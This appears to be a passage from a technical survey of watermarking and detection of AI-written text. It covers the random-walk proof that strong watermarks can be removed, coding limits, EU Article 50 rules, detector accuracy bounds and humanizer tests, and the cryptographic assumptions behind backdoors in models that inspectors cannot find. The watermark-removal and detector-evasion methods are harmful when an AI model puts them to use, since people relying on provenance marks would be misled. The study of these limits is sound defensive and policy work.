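Anthropic claims only that its watermark survives light editing, and no watermark can survive every attempt to remove it. The company also doesn't claim that a detected watermark proves authorship. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations carry the watermark too, so anyone can put it on another person's ideas by asking Claude to translate them.

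Anthropic also says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could identify customers without adding anything to the text, by giving each one a separate key and checking which key matches. Nobody outside the company can currently verify how it assigns its keys.

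## Why a watermark cannot survive every attempt to remove it

Anthropic says its watermark survives light editing but promises nothing more. No company could safely promise that a watermark will survive everything, because *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can judge how good a response is and can make small changes that often enough leave it just as good. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermarking scheme the company uses.

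### What a strong watermark would have to withstand

Suppose a student gets a watermarked essay from a language model and wants to hand in something that earns the same grade without setting off the detector. Earlier attacks paraphrased the text, which often left some of the original wording in place or made the writing worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that any other essay of the same quality will do, even if it makes different points.

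They therefore define success by quality. A function Q gives every response y to a prompt x a score between 0 and 1. A watermark is strong if no efficient attacker can turn a watermarked response y into a response y′ that the detector misses and for which

Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. Its detector at least recognises text that someone has copied and pasted.

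The definition also limits false positives. For any fixed text, the probability that the detector flags it must be at most some small number ε when the company picks its key at random.

In every other respect, the setting favours the company. The key is secret, the detector may use the prompt as well as the response, and the company may alter the network to embed the watermark. The attacker can only query the model, and may have much less computing power than the company. An impossibility result in this setting also covers watermarks with public detectors, because those are harder to protect.

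### A random walk through good answers

The proof makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a changed response is at least as good as the original.
- **Making small changes.** The attacker has a random way of changing a response slightly, for example by replacing a few words, and each attempt has at least some fixed probability p of keeping the quality. A series of such changes can also lead from any good response to any other in a reasonable number of steps.

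The attacker makes a small change, checks the result, and undoes the change if the response has become worse than the original. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good responses. If the walk can reach every good response and doesn't get stuck in a regular cycle, then after enough steps the probability of being at any particular response is almost the same for every starting point.

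The company picked the key independently of the attacker's way of making changes, so the key affected only the starting point. The final response is therefore no more closely related to the key than a text by someone who has never seen the model's writing. The limit on false positives means that the detector flags such a text with probability at most ε. To catch the attacker more often than that, the detector would also have to flag innocent writers' texts more often.

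For example, suppose an essay has 100 places where either of two words would work equally well, and the watermark consists of the choices the software made there. Each step of the walk picks one place at random and then picks one of its two words at random. After 100 steps, about 37 of the original choices are untouched. After 1,000 steps, the chance that even one is untouched is below 0.5%. If half the attempted changes spoil the essay and have to be undone, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts. The essay is then a random pick from 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ones.

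In the general theorem, the number of attempts is proportional to t/p, where t is the number of steps the walk takes before its current response barely depends on the starting one. The attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the probability that the detector wrongly flags an unmarked text. If ε is 10%, the attacker's probability of success is about 45%. The factor of one half appears because the basic version of the theorem assumes that the walk works only for starting responses of at least median quality. If it also works for worse ones, the probability rises towards 1 − ε. No attacker can be sure of doing better, since the detector may flag even an unrelated text with probability ε.

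### Tests on text and images

Zhang and colleagues tried this approach on three published text watermarks, which they applied to 200-token continuations of news articles. The open model Llama-2-7B wrote the continuations. The detection scores below are averages, in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The last column shows how GPT-4 compared the texts before and after removal, where −1 means a strong preference for the original and +1 a strong preference for the altered version.

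| How the watermark works | Score before | Score after | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours secret sets of words that vary with the context | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Similar, with proven resistance to a limited number of edits | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

A detector with a threshold of 1.645 wrongly flags about 5% of unmarked texts, and all three averages fell below that threshold. The first average is so close to it that many individual passages probably still scored above it. But a university would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more of these passages. The quality scores are less certain than the detection scores because they cover only texts from which the researchers had removed the watermark, and because a language model assigned them.

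The attack used a much weaker language model to propose changes and a separate check to reject the bad ones. When the weaker model wrote 40 news continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. So the attack worked without an unmarked model that could write equally good text by itself.

The same approach weakened two image watermarks. Before the attack, the average probability of a signal that strong appearing by chance was 6 in a million for one scheme and 18 in a million for the other. Afterwards it was 6% and 21%. The images lost slightly more quality than some of the texts did. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the model that proposed the changes was not much weaker than the watermarked models.

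### When an attacker can meet the two conditions

Some prompts have only one good answer. If a user asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, any change makes the response wrong, so the walk can't take a step. But the company can't watermark the response either, for the same reason it can't mark the word after "Principia". A watermark needs many good answers, so that each key can correspond to a small share of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that wherever watermarking is possible, the response can also be changed slightly and still be good.

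The walk also needs the good answers to be connected, so the two requirements aren't quite the same. Suppose a program could use either of two algorithms, and no program halfway between them runs. An attacker who makes only small changes can rename variables and reorder lines but can't get from one algorithm to the other. These changes would remove a watermark in the variable names but not one in the choice of algorithm. The attacker could try larger changes, which the theorem allows, but fewer of them would leave a working program.

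Nobody has calculated how many steps the walk needs on real text before the result no longer depends on the starting text. In the experiments, the researchers chose the number of steps by how far the detection scores had fallen. This is enough to defeat a particular detector, but a better one might still find traces of the original.

Judging quality could be the harder condition to meet. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a response is usually no harder than writing one, and that the attacker can even ask the watermarked model to grade the altered versions. This seems right for a school essay, but in a long legal contract, a small change to one clause might do serious damage that a weak judge doesn't notice. If each accepted change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a hidden error, 1,000 accepted changes have about a 63% chance of introducing at least one. The attacker has the same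 problem as a developer who supervises a model on work that is hard to check, so better methods of scalable oversight would also help people remove watermarks without damaging the text.

Zhang and colleagues expect both conditions to become easier to meet as models improve, though they don't have a formal proof. Better models are better judges, and models that handle images and sound can judge those too. Stronger models can also follow more detailed instructions, which leave less room for a watermark.

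They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and a user also asks that a certain number computed from the text fall in a range so narrow that only about one of those answers qualifies. A model that obeyed would have no other answers to choose from, and so no way to hide a watermark in its choice. In 2023, models could not follow such instructions. Even a model that can compute the number might have to search through too many candidates to be feasible, since an essay like the one above has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence of a general tendency than of a practical attack.

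### An exact limit for codes

The random-walk theorem doesn't give the amount of change that is enough to destroy a watermark. Francati and colleagues calculate it for watermarks that work like error-correcting codes. They use a simplified object called a zero-bit tamper-detection code, which carries no message. An encoder with a secret key produces a codeword of n symbols, each from an alphabet of q symbols. A decoder with the same key labels any string "valid", "tampered" or "invalid". It has to meet two requirements:

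- **Soundness.** A string that someone picked without the key almost always gets the label "invalid".
- **Tamper detection.** An altered codeword almost always gets the label "tampered".

Any robust watermark for responses of a fixed length provides such a code. The codewords are the model's responses to a fixed prompt, and the code labels a text "tampered" if the watermark detector flags it and "invalid" otherwise. Any limit on these codes therefore also applies to the watermarks.

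The limit is reached when a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols have been altered, where q is the number of possible symbols. For bits, this is the one half mentioned earlier. An editor who replaces every symbol with a random one alters about that fraction, because each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q. Soundness requires the decoder to label the resulting random string "invalid", while tamper detection requires the label "tampered", and the decoder can give only one label.

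This argument needs no hardness assumption and no judge of quality. It also applies to detectors with many false positives. If a detector flags half of all random strings, it also flags only about half of the codewords altered in this way, so its verdict does not help tell the two apart.

Below the limit, a simple code works. The key is a random string that is also the codeword, and the decoder counts how many bits differ from it. With 1,000 bits, an unrelated string differs in about 500 places, with a standard deviation of 16. A decoder that accepts anything with fewer than 400 differences tolerates changes to almost 40% of the bits and wrongly accepts an unrelated string less than once in a billion times. With longer codewords, the decoder can tolerate changes to a share of the bits closer to one half.

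This code would make a poor watermark because every response would contain the same codeword, which an observer would soon notice. The pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn avoid this repetition and hide the codeword from observers, yet they can tolerate independent random changes up to the same limit.

These positive results are compatible with the random-walk theorem because they cover only limited changes. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, even the most robust pseudorandom code provides a weak watermark. For text, the coding limit alone isn't much of a threat, because replacing every word at random destroys the watermark but also turns the essay into gibberish. If each token counts as one symbol from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is reached only when 99.999% of the tokens have changed. The random walk is dangerous because it can change as much of the text as necessary while preserving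 its quality.

Watermarks in images are more fragile. Francati and colleagues tested one that hides a pseudorandom codeword in the signs of the 16,384 numbers from which an image generator builds a picture. Noise, blur, colour changes and heavy compression altered at most about a third of the signs, and the watermark remained detectable. But an ordinary edit to the picture's framing, which viewers would hardly notice, altered about half of the signs, and detection failed in all of the more than a thousand cases tested.

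The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to such an edit, which moves the picture's information around instead of erasing it as random replacement does. A detector that first worked out how the framing had changed might still recover the watermark.

### Careless users and open models

Weak watermarks still have uses, and Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that companies should give up on them. These watermarks can help developers keep AI-generated text out of their training data, and help people trace exact copies of a text or image. They also catch people who paste in a model's answer without editing it, and make cheating and spreading misinformation harder for others who try. But a weak watermark is informative mainly when a detector finds it. If the detector finds nothing, a person may have written the text, or someone may have removed the watermark.

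For disinformation, Zhang and colleagues suggest that where an item came from often matters more than whether an AI system made it. Cryptography can help establish an item's origin. For example, a news agency could digitally sign its photographs so that readers could check that a picture came from the agency. An attacker gains nothing by stripping the signature, because readers would then have less reason to trust the picture.

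Watermarks are easier to avoid when a model's weights can be downloaded. Most text watermarks change only how each token is randomly drawn, so a user who runs the model on a private computer can switch back to ordinary sampling and get text with no watermark. Some image schemes train the watermark into the network, which makes it harder to leave out, but someone who has the weights can also change them. The random-walk theorem covers these schemes as well.

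### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

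The words "as far as this is technically feasible" mean that the law doesn't require a strong watermark. According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines on Article 50 counted a solution as feasible if a provider could implement it with currently available technology, regardless of the provider's resources. If the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues hold, no technology can provide a strong watermark, so a provider doesn't break the law by failing to offer one. But a provider can't use the theorem to justify a watermark that is much easier to remove than the best ones available.

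A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, sets out how providers can comply. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for this purpose in July. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories add digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to their output. They must give the public a free way to check for the marks and, by February 2, 2027, make their detectors work together. IPTC notes that no existing technique meets all four of the law's criteria.

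A public detector helps readers, but it also helps attackers, who can keep editing until it no longer finds the watermark. The code addresses deliberate removal partly by having signatories contractually forbid their users to remove the metadata. This does little for plain text, which loses its metadata when someone copies it into another document.

For text, the code suggests keeping logs of what a model has written to complement the other measures, according to the law firm PLMJ. A log can identify a lightly edited copy even if the watermark is too weak to detect. It can't identify text produced by a complete random walk, because that text is no more similar to the original than any other good answer is.

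CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* reports that the draft asked providers to document how well their marks resist adversarial manipulation. A provider could do this honestly for a weak watermark by listing the edits the watermark survives and the share of texts on which it fails.

Some exemptions cover the outputs that are hardest to watermark. Reed Smith lists source code, short outputs and translations among them. A co-chair of the code's drafting group, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), puts the threshold for short texts at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and says a watermark can reduce the quality of writing below that length.

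The marking requirement only partly covers open models. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) require providers of complete open-source AI systems to mark their output, but only encourage marking by those who publish a model that is not itself a system. A company that builds a chatbot from downloaded weights must therefore mark the chatbot's output, but the company that published the weights does not have to. The guidelines also exempt people who use AI privately from the separate duty to label certain content, and give students' homework as an example. A student who runs downloaded weights at home can thus produce an unmarked essay even if the model's publisher has done everything Article 50 requires.

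## Telling AI-written text from human text without a watermark

Without a watermark, no secret key can help a university recognise an AI-written essay, but the university can still use a detector that looks for statistical differences between human and AI writing. In 2023, two groups proved theorems about how well any such detector can work. Both groups came mainly from machine learning, not cryptography, and most of their members were at the University of Maryland.

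### The distance between two kinds of writing

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) models human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible essays. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of essays. For example, if 60% of AI essays and 30% of human essays fall into some set, and no other set has a larger gap, the distance is 0.3. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means no essay could come from both. TV is also the largest advantage any test can have, however long it takes to run, whereas computational indistinguishability, defined earlier, limits only the advantage of efficient tests.

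A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

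Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.3, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. The texts a detector flags form a set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most 0.3. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts therefore catches at most 31% of AI texts, and it can catch all of them only if it flags at least 70% of human texts. The AUROC is the area under the graph of the catch rate against the false-positive rate. The limit cuts a triangle with two sides of 0.7 off the unit square, so this area is at most 1 − 0.245 = 0.755.

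A university would want a much more accurate detector, such as one that catches 90% of AI essays while flagging only 1% of human ones. That requires a distance of at least 0.89.

The proof needs no hardness assumption because the bound depends on what the text contains. If both distributions could have produced an essay, no amount of computation can establish for certain which one did. Cryptography matters only because real software picks tokens with a pseudorandom generator. A detector with unlimited time could try every key and see whether the model would have produced exactly this text, so the distance between the distributions is, strictly speaking, close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore prove another version of the bound for efficient detectors, which adds a negligible term if the pseudorandom generator is secure.

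### Better models and paraphrasing

The bound is discouraging only if the distance is small, and nobody can measure the distance for whole essays because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it will shrink as models get better at imitating people. As evidence, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from. They sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and estimated the distance between the resulting sequences. The distance was smaller for larger models. But merging tokens can only hide differences between two kinds of text, so each estimate is a lower limit on the real distance, which may have fallen too, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

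Their argument about paraphrasing applies the same bound to all texts with a given meaning. If a paraphrasing model rewords a passage much as people would, detectors can't reliably tell its versions from human ones. In their 2023 experiments, paraphrasing GPT-2 text lowered the AUROC of DetectGPT, a detector from the same year, from 0.965 to 0.598.

### Collecting more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to work with. For example, a social media platform that suspects an account is a bot can look at hundreds of its posts.

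Suppose again that 60% of AI posts and 30% of human posts fall into some set. Among 100 posts by one account, about 60 should fall into the set if the account is a bot and about 30 if it belongs to a person. The platform can therefore flag the account if the count is 45 or more. By a standard bound on random fluctuations, each kind of error has a probability of at most 1.1%. The distance between collections of 100 posts is therefore at least 0.978, compared with 0.3 for single posts, and the best detector has an AUROC of at least 0.98. In general, for n independent samples at a distance of δ each, the distance is at least

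1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2).

The number of samples needed grows as 1/δ², so at a distance of 0.1 the platform would need 900 posts for the same guarantee. Detection is possible with enough samples unless the distance is exactly zero. Chakraborty and colleagues took this argument from an appendix to Salil Vadhan's 1999 thesis on zero-knowledge proofs, a topic in cryptography.

The two theorems are compatible, since one limits what a detector can learn from a single sample and the other applies to many. But the second theorem requires independent samples from the same source, which a university rarely has. A student usually hands in one essay per assignment, as Sadasivan and colleagues point out, and the essays of a whole class have different authors. An account shared by a person and a model also fails the requirement, because its text comes from two sources.

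Splitting one essay into sentences doesn't produce independent samples, because the sentences share a topic and a line of thought. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, using a number ρ between 0 and 1 for how strongly each sample follows the earlier ones. In this version, the required number of samples grows with the number of dependent ones. If all the sentences depend on one another and the distance is 0.3, the formula gives a guarantee only when ρ is below about 0.15. Above that, the required number of sentences is always larger than the number in the essay. Longer texts are usually easier to classify in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a tightly connected essay.

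### An average student and a particular one

Both theorems compare AI writing with a single probability distribution for human writing, but no single distribution describes every writer. Suppose 95% of students write nothing like a language model, and the other 5% write exactly like one. The distance between the average student's writing and the model's is then 0.95. A detector can catch every AI essay and have an AUROC of 0.975, while wrongly flagging only 5% of honest essays. But that 5% is every honest essay by the students who write like the model.

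*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) turns this into a bound. If a university requires a false-positive rate of at most α for every student, the detector can catch at most a share α + δ of AI essays, where δ is the distance between the model's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. With α = 1% and δ = 0.05, the detector catches at most 6%. Similarly, if a detector catches 80% of AI essays and the distance between the model's writing and that of some group of students is 0.6, it must wrongly flag at least 20% of that group's essays.

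Nobody knows these distances for real students, and Garland presents the numbers as illustrations. An experiment can show that a distance is large by producing a detector that works, but it can't easily show that a distance is small, because a detector that fails may just be a bad one.

Early detectors treated some groups much worse than others. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Many detectors at the time relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words.

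The best detectors may no longer have this bias. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants.

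Which detector wrongly flags fewer pages can depend on the type of site. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer pages than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites. To estimate how much of the web contains AI text, they therefore corrected for errors separately by language, text length and type of site, using pages from before 2022 to measure false positives. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI text in August 2026.

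### What a 1% false-positive rate means

As with a watermark detector, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 100 false flags among 10,000 honest essays. How much a flag proves depends on how many other essays are AI-written. Suppose the detector catches 95% of those:

| AI-written essays, in addition to 10,000 honest ones | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
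|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a teacher who sees only the flag can't tell which row applies, even if the detector reports "98% AI". Schnell explains that such a number may be a raw score or an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written. Even if it is a probability, it may be based on a different share of AI essays than this class has.

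Errors also add up over a degree. A student who hands in 20 honest essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If they aren't, fewer students get a false flag, but some of them get several.

### How well detectors work now

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag less than 1% of human passages in many kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested several detectors on 1,992 human passages from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews, and on AI versions of the same passages. Depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged 0% to 0.75% of the human passages, GPTZero 0% to 2.4%, and Originality.ai 0% to 2.2%. These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested on.

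Two studies from 2026 used the detectors' default settings or a fixed threshold. The research group Epoch AI tested the detectors on passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, and on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers and had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite them. They then ran the rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors. The table shows how much of each kind of text the detectors flagged.

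| Text | Study | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| AI text from a short prompt | Epoch AI | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| AI text imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Human abstracts from 2013–2015 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| AI rewrites of those abstracts | Karr and colleagues | 80.6% | 55.8% | not tested |
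| The same rewrites after the humanizer | Karr and colleagues | 1.5% | 4.0% | not tested |

Even if the 495 passages were independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 false flags among 10,000 human-written essays. Published authors may also be easier to recognise as human than students are.

The results for short prompts are evidence against the prediction that better models would be harder to detect. A detector that catches nearly all AI text and flags almost no human text can exist only if the distance is close to 1. The distance is therefore still large for 500-word passages in chatbots' ordinary style, even though these chatbots are far more capable than GPT-2. One reason may be that developers train chat models to do more than imitate human text, which leaves them with a recognisable style. *Measuring,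 Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) examines this style and ranks Pangram first among seven detectors, ahead of GPTZero.

A user who tries to avoid that style is more likely to evade detection. When Epoch AI gave each model five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the resulting texts. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%.

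Humanizers are a bigger threat, but the evidence about them is mixed. In 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram still caught nearly all AI text that the humanizer StealthGPT had reworded, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did worse. A year later, in tests by Karr and colleagues, text reworded by Undetectable AI evaded both Pangram and GPTZero almost completely. The studies used different tools and kinds of text, and detector makers can retrain their tools on a new humanizer's output. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the reworded abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless to a student.

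Human readers do worse than the software. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers had an AUROC of 0.70 at identifying the essays that GPTZero had classified as AI-written.

Text that a person wrote and a model polished is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether it counts as AI-written. When Gemini improved the prose of the 2013–2015 abstracts without seeing the rest of the paper, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. These detections are correct if the aim is to find any use of AI, but they are false accusations if the university allows help with wording. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that even Pangram has a high false-positive rate under some definitions of AI text, and recommends testing detectors separately for each use. In the study by Karr and colleagues, an author who openly used AI to polish an abstract was far more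 likely to be flagged than one who had AI write it and then ran it through the humanizer.

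## What the theorems assume, and how AI codebreaking bears on them

The AUROC bound on detectors of AI text doesn't rely on a hardness assumption, so it stays true however fast computers and algorithms become. Many of the results on backdoors, watermarks and single-prover proofs do rely on one, and in 2026 AI systems began to find attacks on cryptography that experts had missed.

| Result | Hardness assumption | Lost if the assumption fails |
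|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that queries can't find (secret tag) | None | – |
| Backdoor that only the key holder can trigger (signatures) | One-way functions exist | Snoogle's monopoly on triggers |
| White-box backdoor in random Fourier features | Continuous LWE is hard | Proof that inspectors can't find it |
| White-box backdoors in random ReLU networks and in the trained classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard | Proof that inspectors can't find them |
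| Backdoors in obfuscated networks, and the limit on efficient defenders when the model can be any program | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Proof that inspectors or defenders fail |
| Backdoor in the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues | None for hiding it; lattice problems are hard, for keeping outsiders from finding similar keys | The trainer's advantage over outsiders |
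| Self-correction, and the VC-dimension limit on defence | None | – |
| Basic, doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate | None | – |
| Single-prover spot checks that stop all cheaters | None | – |
| Single-prover spot checks that stop efficient cheaters, and zero-knowledge proofs with signed answers | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Protection against false proofs |
| Incremental proofs of Goldwasser and Kalai | LWE is hard | Protection against false proofs |
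| Undetectable watermark of 2023 | One-way functions exist | Proof that users can't notice it |
| Pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn | LPN takes more than about 2^(√n) steps, or no polynomial-time algorithm solves LPN or planted XOR | Proof that users can't notice the watermark |
| Edit-resistant codes of Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Shuffled, relabelled and noisy Reed–Solomon codewords look random | Proof that users can't notice the watermark |
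| Removal of watermarks by random walk | None, but the attacker must be able to judge quality and make small changes | – |
| AUROC bound for text detectors | None | – |

The black-box backdoor has two rows because a random secret tag already hides it from queries, and only the further protection that signatures add depends on cryptography.

### A signature scheme and a weakened cipher

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find such a symmetry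 until Mythos did.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take about five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Larger keys are still impractical to recover, and doubling the key size restores the original security but removes much of what made HAWK attractive. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

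The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge its security margin. Mythos sped up the best attack of its type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take about 10¹⁵ years to collect at a billion a second. This speedup does not weaken pseudorandom functions built from full AES, which a watermark might use.

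Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On November 30, Anthropic published the lattice results mentioned at the start. They fill four papers, with 132 main theorems checked in Lean, according to *人类最强加密防线被破解？* in the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026). The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain module lattices, which have extra symmetry.

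The algorithm attacks module lattices, whose coordinates come in blocks. Shifting the numbers in every block of a lattice point one place to the right, and returning the last number in each block to the front with its sign reversed, always gives another point of the lattice. For example, a lattice with one block of four coordinates that contains (3, 1, 0, 2) must also contain (−2, 3, 1, 0). Designers like this symmetry because it lets a short list of numbers describe a large lattice, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. In an unstructured lattice, every block has length one, so the rule only means that the lattice contains the negative of each of its points, which is true of every lattice and gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

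CIRG explain that the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps for a fixed number of blocks of length n. This is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ when n = 1,024.

Such formulas are a poor guide to how many operations an attack needs at any particular size. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, issued by the US standards body NIST, use blocks of length 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴. But the O in the exponent hides a constant that multiplies the 64, and the exponent also grows with the number of blocks. CIRG estimate that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of both standards. Older attacks need far fewer, though still too many to carry out. The standards also gain security by adding blocks of the same length, so the improvement doesn't apply to how they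 scale.

CIRG expect others to improve the attack soon, but don't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Anthropic is more cautious about the future. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote its view that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

For unstructured lattices, by contrast, Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. CIRG call this meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems of this kind. The group's members know the material well but have a stake in it. They include Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper, and Yael Kalai and Alessandro Chiesa, who designed some of the single-prover protocols.

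Other discoveries remain secret. On December 2, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They named no systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said three days later that these discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports one expert's inference that the discoveries affect a common type of elliptic curve, used in many of today's digital signatures. Nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed this publicly.

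### What the attacks change in the table

**One-way functions.** The theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists. The attack on HAWK doesn't refute that, and a break of elliptic-curve signatures wouldn't either. Snoogle can use any signature scheme that is still secure. If Snoogle had already delivered a model using a scheme that was later broken, someone who could read the network could extract the public key and forge triggers. A tester limited to queries would gain nothing from the break, because queries don't reveal the key.

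**Continuous LWE.** The November attack does not undermine the assumption that continuous LWE is hard. An efficient method for continuous LWE would yield a quantum attack on every lattice, so the problem is hard as long as some lattices are hard for quantum computers. An algorithm for lattices with a special symmetry rules out those lattices as the hard ones, but unstructured lattices remain candidates, and the new evidence makes them look somewhat safer.

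Even a quasi-polynomial attack on continuous LWE itself would leave the 2022 theorem formally true, because the theorem rules out only polynomial-time tests. But such an attack could still expose every backdoor small enough to use. If Snoogle's secret vector had 100 non-zero entries and the attack had no hidden constants, it would take 100^(log₂ 100), or about 2⁴⁴, steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about five hours.

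**LWE and the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis.** A separate attack uses the October algorithm for logical formulas. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with heavy prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, translates structured LWE into a network of logical constraints. The algorithm solves a network of size N in about 2^(N/√log N) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, without a quantum computer. The abstract lists unstructured LWE among the extensions, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on symmetry. But it is slower than quasi-polynomial time and would beat older methods only at astronomical sizes. It therefore contradicts neither the assumption behind the white-box backdoor nor the one behind Goldwasser and Kalai's incremental proofs. A developer who implemented those proofs with structured lattices to save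 time would be relying on a different and now less certain assumption.

**Learning parity with noise.** None of the published attacks above targets LPN, which Christ and Gunn's codes rely on. Their first assumption is stronger than the others in the table, since it fails if anyone solves LPN in fewer than about 2^(√n) steps. A quasi-polynomial attack would refute it, but an attack as slow as Smart's would not. For a problem of size 10,000, ignoring constants, an attack that slow would take about 2²⁷⁰⁰ steps, while the assumption rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2¹⁰⁰.

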